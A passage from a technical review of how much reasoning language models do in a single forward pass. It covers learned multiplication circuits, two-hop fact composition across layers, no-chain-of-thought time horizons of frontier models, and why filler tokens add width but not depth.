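In the successful model, each first-layer attention head attends mostly to two digits at each position, one from each factor, and stores information about their product there. To produce an answer digit, the second layer retrieves this information from the positions that hold the relevant products. For the hundreds digit of 347 × 586, these are 7×5, 4×8 and 3×6, along with products from lower columns for the carry. A linear probe also recovered the column's sum with carry, ĉₖ, much more accurately from this model's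 activations than from the other model's.

To test whether learning these sums was the missing step, they trained a new two-layer model without any written steps, but also trained it to predict ĉₖ from two of its attention heads at every answer position. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy.

This resembles the hints that Li and colleagues gave their models. Hints were enough for multiplication but not for long S5 words, as one would expect if only S5 requires growing depth. The comparison is loose because the models and input lengths differed, but the contrast fits the boundary between TC0 and NC1 better than the failures at multiplication do.

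In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in integer multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. At every step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from each cell to the next, so only neighbouring cells interact. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then correctly multiplied all test numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

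But for 4,096 bits the network needed 4,106 steps, so this method replaces long-range dependencies with a long series of steps, which a single forward pass can't perform. The grid also contains the partial products from the start, and Wei trained the network on the correct result of every step. The experiment shows that the rule is simple, but it doesn't show that a transformer could easily learn to multiply in one pass. Wei also trained transformers on the same grid. They learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

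Wei reports that Qiu and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0 to 99.9 per cent while keeping the usual layout. They combined techniques such as reversing the answer, adding layers, starting with shorter problems and balancing the training data. The result is further evidence that the task is learnable, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the extra layers.

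### How models represent digits

The successful model of Bai and colleagues stores digits in a way that suits arithmetic. Its activations for a digit n are close to a combination of a constant and a few periodic functions, including

(−1)^n, cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5)

The first is positive for even digits and negative for odd ones. The other two together place each digit at a corner of a pentagon. Plotted in three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a parallel one, with each digit directly across from the digit that differs from it by 5.

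Six periodic terms explained 99 per cent of the variation between digits in a typical final-layer activation and 84 per cent in the input embeddings. Because there are only ten digits, six terms would explain about 56 per cent of even a random pattern, so the evidence is stronger for the final layer. The model trained only on answers showed no obvious pattern.

Periodic functions are useful because they turn adding numbers into adding angles. If each digit n corresponds to an angle of 36n degrees, 7 and 8 add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, or the digit 5. The model gets this last digit of 15 without treating the carry separately, but it needs another method to compute the carry.

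Pretrained language models seem to use similar representations for addition. Bai and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that large language models add with trigonometric functions, and Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who concluded that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or partial rules instead of one algorithm. These findings are compatible, since a periodic representation can supply the last digit while other rules narrow the size of the answer.

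*Close enough?* (2026) found a related pattern in the wrong digits of small language models' multiplication answers. On products of two three-digit numbers, where accuracy was 26.5 per cent, wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity (even or odd) 91 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 44 per cent, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

To get this parity right, a model must usually determine whether the column sum and the incoming carry are even or odd, so it does more than guess the digit from the first or last digits of the factors. A separate representation of parity, like the one Bai and colleagues found, would explain these errors, but the errors alone can't show that it exists. The pattern appeared in small Qwen3.5 models but not in Gemma, although both tokenize numbers one digit at a time.

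### Current models answering directly

Language models have improved at multiplication since 2023, but only by a few digits. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, while five-digit ones are still beyond frontier models. The paper therefore compares models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B on 1,000 four-digit multiplications, with instructions to give only the number.

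Depth is an unlikely reason for the failure at five digits, since GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, can be trained to multiply nine-digit numbers. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of multiplication problems, saw the written steps first, and wrote its answers starting with the units digit. A general language model usually starts with the highest digit, and its tokeniser may make the digit columns harder to separate. Llama 3, for example, reads whole numbers of up to three digits as a single token. Retesting the model that failed at five digits, with spaces between all digits and the answer in reverse order, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the format.

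## Can language models combine two or more facts without writing the first one down?

Language models often fail to combine two facts they can recall separately when they have to answer immediately. A model may correctly identify John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his wife, yet give the wrong name when asked to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The unstated name that links the two facts, here John Lennon, is called the bridge entity. The model has to retrieve the facts from its weights, whereas most of the tasks in the previous sections came with the information needed to solve them.

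For any given number of hops, a transformer of some fixed depth is enough. The known limits on function composition apply only to single layers or to unrealistically long prompts, so they don't explain why a model with dozens of layers would fail at two hops.

### One question through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six open-weight models with 32 to 80 layers process questions like this one. The description of the bridge entity ends at the word "Imagine", where the early layers retrieve John Lennon. The middle layers pass information about him to the last word, "is", where the model produces its answer. Later layers then retrieve his spouse.

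To see which entity a vector represents, Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. It copies the vector into a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. The table shows the average layer at which each stage first became visible in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, on questions it answered correctly:

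| Stage | Position | Average layer |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity is readable | End of its description ("Imagine") | 8 |
| Information about it reaches the end of the prompt | Last word ("is") | 15 |
| The answer is readable | Last word | 17 |
| A feed-forward step makes the answer the top candidate for output | Last word | 33 |

This works only if the model finds the bridge entity early enough for later layers to supply the second fact. Suppose only layers 5 to 10 contain the fact that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. If a question about his wife names Lennon, his name goes through these layers and the model answers correctly. In the two-hop question, information about him reaches the last word only around layer 15. It can't go back to layer 5 within the same forward pass, so the model can't use the fact, even though earlier layers contain it.

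*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) estimates how often models would fail because the two facts are stored in the wrong order across their layers. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time. Models may also store some facts in several places, which would help. So if layer order were the only problem, models should still answer at least half of all two-hop questions correctly.

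### Signs of a hidden first step

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they converted the activations at the end of the song title into a probability for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", which he didn't sing. If the model identifies the singer, his name should be more probable in the original prompt than in the changed one. This was true for up to 71 per cent of prompts in the 7B model, depending on the layer, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

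To test the second hop, the researchers changed the activations so that the bridge entity's name became more probable, then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did about 60 per cent of the time. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

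The combined result is weaker than it looks, because two unrelated effects that occur 70 per cent and 60 per cent of the time will coincide 42 per cent of the time by chance. But the rate varied widely between types of question, and for up to 23 per cent of the types, the two effects occurred together in more than 80 per cent of cases. The first effect became more common in larger models, while the second stayed about the same.

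These tests don't measure whether the model answers correctly, and Yang and colleagues note that the route they found may not be the one that determines the answer. Biran and colleagues therefore compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since the model might be guessing.

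In the failed cases, the bridge entity was readable at the end of its description 41 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so the first hop had often worked and the problem in those cases came later. Biran and colleagues report that models generally found the bridge entity in a later layer when they failed, which would leave fewer layers for the second hop. In Llama 3 8B, the average was layer 12 in failed cases and layer 9 in successful ones. However, in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

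They also tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They ran the model on a question, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. The copied vector then goes through some layers a second time, including layers that may contain the missing fact. This recovered the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

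These percentages probably overestimate how many failures come from late hops. Biran and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model both access to facts in its earlier layers and more layers in total, so the result can't show whether the second fact was in the wrong place or the model had run out of layers.

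### Removing memorised associations

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. For example, a prompt might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together in the training data, a model can answer correctly from that memorised association, without using the fact that she was born in 1984.

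*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) found that such associations could affect most of an earlier benchmark, Compositional Celebrities. For 85 per cent of its questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a large public training corpus.

They then built a benchmark of 7,232 questions, called SOCRATES, in which the subject and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they also removed questions that it could answer without being told the subject, as well as replies in which it wrote down the bridge entity. The score is the share of questions a model answered correctly out of those for which it knew both facts. They tested 41 models, and these two did best:

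| Model | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o answered 92.8 per cent of all the questions correctly when it could write a chain of thought. The low overall scores without a chain of thought mostly reflect the questions about years, because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country.

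The number of layers can't explain the difference between countries and years. The same model answered both kinds of question, both need two hops, and the score excludes questions for which the model got the individual facts wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that training data more often contains facts about a country together, or already combined, than facts about a year. Using Patchscopes on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they could also read out the bridge entity more often when it was a country, so with years the problem may begin at the first hop.

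Larger models did only slightly better. On questions usable for both models in each pair, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Removing the memorised associations and guesses made a bigger difference. Scores were about three times as high on a data set that had the same types of question but lacked these precautions.

The document search is only an approximation for most models, because their developers don't publish the training data. OLMo 7B's training data is public, and Yang and colleagues followed the model through 557 checkpoints. They found 110 suitable questions for which it could recall both facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of these cases it had learned the two separate facts first. Its training data never contained the subject and answer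 in the same sequence. A model can therefore learn to combine facts from ordinary pretraining, but this small model rarely did.

### Teaching a model the two facts separately

Researchers can rule out memorised associations by inventing the facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

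The researchers created 693 pairs of facts like this. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, in 30 different wordings, and the researchers tested them on the two-hop questions.

The models learned the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the bridge entity first. When they had to answer directly, all four performed at chance. The two open-weight models didn't even give the right city a higher probability than a random city from the other answers.

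The order of the layers can't be the whole reason, since it alone should leave accuracy at about 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also controlled the order directly by changing only layers 0 to 12 when they trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts, and only layers 12 to 24 when they trained it on the second facts. The model still didn't do noticeably better than chance. In another experiment, they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the questions in the training data but not for new ones.

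Accuracy rose above zero when the two facts appeared in the same training document, but the model may only have memorised a direct link from Russ to Showing. Accuracy also rose when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated pairs. Then the model couldn't have memorised the answer, but it also didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

The best evidence that a pretrained model can combine two stored facts comes from their last experiment, in which only the first fact was invented. They taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No document in the pretraining data could have linked her to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real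 ones. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, or roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. However, in this experiment the invented fact always came first and the real one, from pretraining, came second, so the result doesn't show that models can also start from a real fact and continue with an invented one.

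### What each extra hop costs

Fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs of facts may also be too little practice for a model to learn a general method. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much practice a small model needs. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from random weights on invented facts about 500 people, such as who each person's instructor or teacher was. The training data included every individual fact and a sample of questions that combined them, like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". They then tested the model on combinations that weren't in the training data.

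All questions started from one of 100 people, and each hop could use any of 20 relations, so every extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20. This table shows the smallest amount of training data, among those tested, with which the model reached 80 per cent accuracy:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
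| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The two-hop figure is the smallest amount of training data tested, so the model might have learned the task with less. On four hops, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy with two million questions but only 6 per cent with one million. A researcher who stopped at one million could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network was too shallow.

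The model needed the extra data mainly because there were more combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. In a smaller data set with ten relations, each extra hop required only four or five times as much data, rather than ten times as much. Training on shorter questions before longer ones also reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with the number of hops.

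Yao and colleagues also found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops, and they proved a lower bound suggesting that this growth may be unavoidable. Probes on the four-hop model showed that it found the bridge entities one after another in successive layers.

In the k-hop lookup task of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, by contrast, each extra layer doubled the number of hops the model could follow. This is probably because the task put the whole chain in the prompt, so the model could look up many links at once. When the facts are in the weights, the model can't look up Lennon's wife before it has found Lennon, unless the weights also contain the combined fact.

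But needing more layers in proportion to the number of hops isn't a severe limit. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and it learned four hops. Current language models usually have several times as many layers, so Yao and colleagues' results give little reason to expect them to fail at two hops for lack of depth. They may fail instead because ordinary text contains too few examples that require a model to combine facts in one pass.

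### Longer chains in newer models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested newer models in January 2026 in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning...*. He built a new data set of questions that chain facts the models had already learned. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Texts about Tesla probably rarely mention radon, so a memorised association is unlikely to help.

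Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, but was near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions. However, Gemini 3 Pro may have done some hidden reasoning before it answered. If so, its scores overstate what it can do in a single forward pass, and the improvement since GPT-4 is smaller than it looks.

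Gemini's accuracy falls faster as hops are added than it would if its mistakes were independent. If it got each hop right independently and with the same probability, a score of 60 per cent on two-hop questions would imply about 77 per cent per hop. It should then get 46 per cent of three-hop questions and 36 per cent of four-hop questions right, but it scored 34 per cent on three hops and close to chance on four. This is consistent with a limit on how many lookups the model can do in sequence. The comparison is rough because some kinds of fact are harder to retrieve than others, and questions of different lengths may use different kinds.

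Longer questions also require a model to recall more facts. Greenblatt therefore included a control in which the model adds the numbers from N separate facts, such as Tesla's age at death and the atomic number of iron. No fact in the sum depends on another, so the model can look them all up in the same layers. If a model can add three such numbers but can't follow a chain of three facts, the chain isn't failing because the model can't recall three facts from one prompt. The control also helps rule out confusion caused by the length of the question. It doesn't show why the chain fails. The model could have too few layers, or its later layers could be unable to retrieve the facts.

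To separate these two explanations, Greenblatt also put the facts into tables in the prompt, so the model could follow the chain by reading and missing knowledge couldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 4.5 answered three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the material. Repetition adds positions to the prompt but no layers, so Opus 4.5 has enough layers for three dependent lookups.

Depth may still limit how many facts a model can combine from its weights. Attention can read a table entry in many layers, while a model can retrieve a stored fact only in the layers that contain it. Three hops through tables may therefore take fewer layers than three hops through memory. But the result does rule out the simplest explanation, that a single forward pass is too short for three steps in a row. By contrast, He and colleagues found that Qwen3 models couldn't follow four rotations listed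 in a prompt, but those models were smaller and had to find each entry among as many as 240 similar ones.

### Does the model take the hops in order?

Biran and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both describe a model that first finds the bridge entity and then uses it to find the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this account doesn't hold for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. They selected questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also got every individual fact right.

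If the model takes the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. These are the average layers at which each first appeared, with the bridge entity read at the subject of the question and the answer at the last token:

| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J-6B, first bridge entity | GPT-J-6B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
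| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J both follow the expected order, with the bridge entity readable before the answer. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's answer is readable at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity. The model is very unlikely to have looked up four facts in sequence by then. GPT-J doesn't show this reversal, although at the last token its answer appears before any of the bridge entities.

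Liu and colleagues propose that early layers activate many facts related to the question, including possible answers, without following the chain of facts step by step, and that attention in later layers then selects the answer that fits. They compare the early trace of the answer to an intuition, and suggest that the step-by-step pattern found in earlier studies is only the most common way models reach the answer.

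Memorised associations are a simpler explanation for much of this. Llama 3 8B answered 41 per cent (275 of 672) of the four-hop questions for which it knew all the facts, while Gemini 3 Pro was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. A small model from 2024 is very unlikely to be better at following chains. MQuAKE probably contains many questions whose answers a model can guess from the subject or the wording, and checking that the model knows every individual fact doesn't remove them. For those questions, the answer could easily be readable before the bridge entity is.

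An early trace of the answer also doesn't have to affect the model's output. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearest reversal, therefore relied less on the early trace than GPT-J, the weaker model. This fits the idea that models fall back on associations when they can't follow the chain.

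The same model can use both routes. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts. Liu and colleagues' evidence makes it doubtful that every correct answer to a long question comes from following the chain, but it doesn't count against the two-step route on two-hop questions, where they found no reversal.

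### Why a model may be unable to use a fact it knows

The two-step account still has to explain why models that find the bridge entity often can't take the second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of the facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only as single facts.

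The researchers then tested new combinations. In the table, a "practised" fact comes from the large group, and an "isolated" fact is one the model saw only on its own. The last column shows results for a looped network, described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
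| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network failed whenever the second fact was isolated, even though it could recall that fact when asked for it directly. Isolating the first fact had much less effect.

The bridge entity was clearly present by layer 5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its vector with one for the same entity from a different fact, the trained model usually still gave the right answer. Vectors from isolated facts also worked, but only later in training, around when the model began to succeed with an isolated first fact. The model had therefore learned a common representation for each entity and could complete the first hop.

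The problem was in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear function could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did on such questions. On a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, starting from the bridge entity. They learn to do this for practised facts, but nothing in the training data teaches them to do it for isolated ones.

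The looped network runs the same four layers twice, so any fact it can look up in the first round is also available in the second. It still has only eight layers in total, so a lack of depth can't have caused the standard network's failures. Looping also helped on natural-language questions built from Wikidata. There, a GPT-style model answered 79 per cent of questions correctly when only the second fact was isolated, and 66 per cent when both were. Another experiment used the standard network but gave its upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of ordinary tokens. This also improved accuracy a lot, without any new two-hop examples.

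Back-patching resembles looping because it sends a vector from a later layer through the earlier layers again. Zhang and colleagues' explanation may therefore account for many of the answers that Biran and colleagues recovered.

This explanation also fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their models failed on fully invented facts, where the second fact had never been part of a two-hop question. When the second fact came from pretraining, Llama 3 8B sometimes succeeded, perhaps because ordinary text had given it practice at using such facts in a second step. Putting the second facts into later layers didn't help, perhaps because the model learned them from questions that contained the bridge entity's name. In a two-hop question, those layers receive the bridge entity as a vector produced by the first lookup, which can be quite different from the vector produced by the name. Balesni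 and colleagues also suggest this kind of mismatch.

The explanation comes from small networks, so it may not carry over fully to large language models. A direct test would be to reverse the order in Balesni and colleagues' last experiment, putting a real fact first and an invented one second. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a pretrained model should fail to combine the facts, even though it has learned both and has more than enough layers.

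## How much do frontier models solve without written reasoning, and why do filler tokens help?

The experiments described so far each use one kind of problem. Other researchers have tried to measure how much a model can do without written reasoning across many kinds of question, comparing questions by how long a person would need to answer them. Some models solve more of these questions when filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, appear between the question and the answer. Filler tokens add no layers, so these gains are evidence about whether the models originally failed because they had too few layers.

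### Difficulty in human minutes

METR, which evaluates AI models, popularised the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt applied this measure to models that had to answer maths problems immediately. He collected 907 competition problems and had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each would take a typical student who qualifies for AIME, an American maths competition. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes.

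Greenblatt avoided the best-known problem sets, such as MATH and old AIME problems, because Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of the answers. Without a chain of thought, it answered 80 to 90 per cent of them correctly, regardless of difficulty.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this to 43 benchmarks, including maths, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and fixed output formats to keep the models from reasoning before they answered.

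The researchers measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with human times, the researchers ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. The second was the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight.

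For each model, they then fitted a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the probability that the model solves a question that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, for example, the model solves 75 per cent of one-minute questions and 9 per cent of half-hour questions.

| Measure | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% interval |
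|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning rather than from models doing more in each forward pass.

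### What the horizon measures

Neither human solving time nor o3-mini's token count measures serial depth. A person with a calculator can multiply two five-digit numbers in seconds, but many language models can't do it in one go. A puzzle that takes a person several minutes can need little depth if most of that time goes into checking options that a network could check in parallel. The 1,500 tokens that o3-mini writes don't form a chain of 1,500 dependent steps, since reasoning models often restate the question, try approaches that fail and check their work.

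Another problem is that a model that has memorised the answer to a three-minute question gets the same credit as one that works it out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, and say that the result tracks reasoning well but imperfectly.

The human times are also uncertain. Using only questions with measured human times gave almost the same doubling time, 349 days, but widened its 95 per cent interval to between 166 days and more than five years. There is also little data on tasks that take people a long time. The main estimate uses only questions with short answers, and only one type of task among them typically takes people more than half an hour. Removing any single benchmark made little difference to the trend.

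*Estimating GPT 6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* puts the newer model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which is far above this trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models had given about 7 minutes for 2028 and 25 minutes for 2030. The estimate is rough because much of the suite is too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on only 4. But the UK AI Security Institute got a similar figure, 30 minutes, from maths problems alone.

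Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, including chains of lookups and logic puzzles. It may have more layers, or training may have taught it to use its layers better. Companies such as OpenAI usually keep the number of layers secret, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

### Erasing the chain on maths problems

He and colleagues let open-weight reasoning models write a full chain of thought, then replaced it and forced an answer. They used three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B.

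On MATH-500, erasing the chain of thought lowered these models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The drop was larger on harder problems, with Qwen3-32B losing 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. With an empty chain, it solved a third of MATH-500 and none of the AIME problems.

The researchers also kept only the first part of the chain. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

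| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems where the kept part states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13% | 16% |
| First 50% | 33% | 38% |
| First 75% | 60% | 68% |

At every cut, accuracy was slightly lower than the share of problems whose answer was already written down. The model therefore seems to have copied the answer when it was there and rarely completed the reasoning in one pass when it wasn't, even with three quarters of the chain available. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which makes sense if the model mainly has to find the sentence with the answer.

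The models still solved between 13 and 33 per cent of MATH-500 without a chain of thought, and the largest model did best. He et al. interpret these problems as the part of the benchmark that needs no serial computation. But the models could have memorised some of the answers, since the problems have been public for years and Greenblatt found signs of memorisation on MATH for Opus 4.5.

They also point out that the loss from erasing the chain stayed about the same as models got larger, and conclude that the number of problems that need the chain doesn't go down. But larger models also solve harder problems when they can write a chain, so a large model could solve many of the small model's problems in one pass, need its chain for new ones, and still show the same loss.

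### Accuracy by number of steps

If a limit on serial steps causes these losses, accuracy without a chain should fall as problems need more steps. This is what Kurtulush found on GSM8K, as mentioned earlier, and also on MATH. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B, with steps counted as calculations on GSM8K and as equations on MATH:

| Steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
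| GSM8K, direct answer | 54% | 54% | 18% | 7% |
| MATH, direct answer | 46% | 31% | 22% | 15% |
| MATH, with a chain | 88% | 88% | 85% | 83% |

On GSM8K, accuracy doesn't fall between one step and two or three, but then drops steeply. A limit of about three steps in one pass would fit this pattern better than independent mistakes at each step. If the 54 per cent accuracy at two or three steps came from a fixed chance of success at each step, that chance would be about 78 per cent, and the model should get about 78 per cent of one-step problems and 29 per cent of five-step problems right. However, there were only 48 one-step problems, and these probably take more than one step, because GSM8K problems take two to eight steps according to the paper that introduced them.

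The decline on MATH is more gradual, perhaps because the number of equations is a poor measure of how many steps depend on each other. A problem may require several equations that a model can solve independently, or one equation that takes many steps. Problems with more steps may also use larger numbers or less familiar methods, and a chain of thought would help with those too.

Kurtulush reports the same decline on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, but these numbers can't be right. The paper reports accuracy without a chain of thought as 29 per cent for the programs with the least nesting, 18 per cent for the next group and 0 for the one after. These figures imply an average of about 16 per cent, but the paper's overall figure for the same model and condition is 62 per cent.

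The link to complexity theory is also weak. The study places GSM8K and MATH among the hardest problems in P, MMLU and ARC in TC0, and HumanEval in L. But complexity classes describe problems whose inputs can grow without limit. A GSM8K question has at most about eight steps, and a circuit of constant depth can carry out any fixed number of arithmetic operations. The question may still need more steps than a particular model can do in one pass, but we can't determine that from the complexity class assigned to it.

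To derive these classes, Kurtulush matched each benchmark to a simple theoretical task, such as parity of a few bits for ARC. Another language model, Gemma 2 27B, then classified 964 individual questions. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), below the target of 0.7 that the study had set in advance. Agreement was 96 per cent on GSM8K but below 5 per cent on ARC and HumanEval. Gemma classified most ARC questions as recalling a fact, which seems more plausible than parity.

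Kurtulush argues that the hypotheses depend only on the broad depth class, not on these labels. But the main correlation, 0.66 between depth and the benefit of chain of thought, uses just two depth values, one for maths and code and one for the multiple-choice tests, so it shows little more than that chain of thought helps more with maths than with multiple-choice questions. The decline within GSM8K is better evidence because it doesn't rely on these labels.

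### Why filler adds width but not depth

In a decoder, each position can only read earlier positions. In the question "What is the atomic number of carbon plus the atomic number of tungsten?", the position of "carbon" can't use the word "tungsten". Only the last few positions can read the whole question, and the model has to produce the answer from those. Adding a hundred filler tokens after the question creates a hundred more positions that can each read all of it, and the final position can collect their results through attention.

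Filler tokens all go through the layers at the same time, so adding them doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of dependent steps. Unlike a written chain of thought, filler can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, because its content is fixed in advance. Filler can therefore replace a written chain of thought only on tasks that a network can do in parallel, as He and colleagues note.

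Suppose a transformer must decide whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero. There are 1,140 possible triples, and each can be checked independently. Filler tokens add positions, which let the network check more triples at once. They would not help in the same way with a chain of 1,140 calculations that each need the previous result.

Repeating the question also adds positions, and it lets the network process each word in the second copy with access to the whole question. For example, "carbon" in the second copy comes after "tungsten" in the first.

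### Which models benefit

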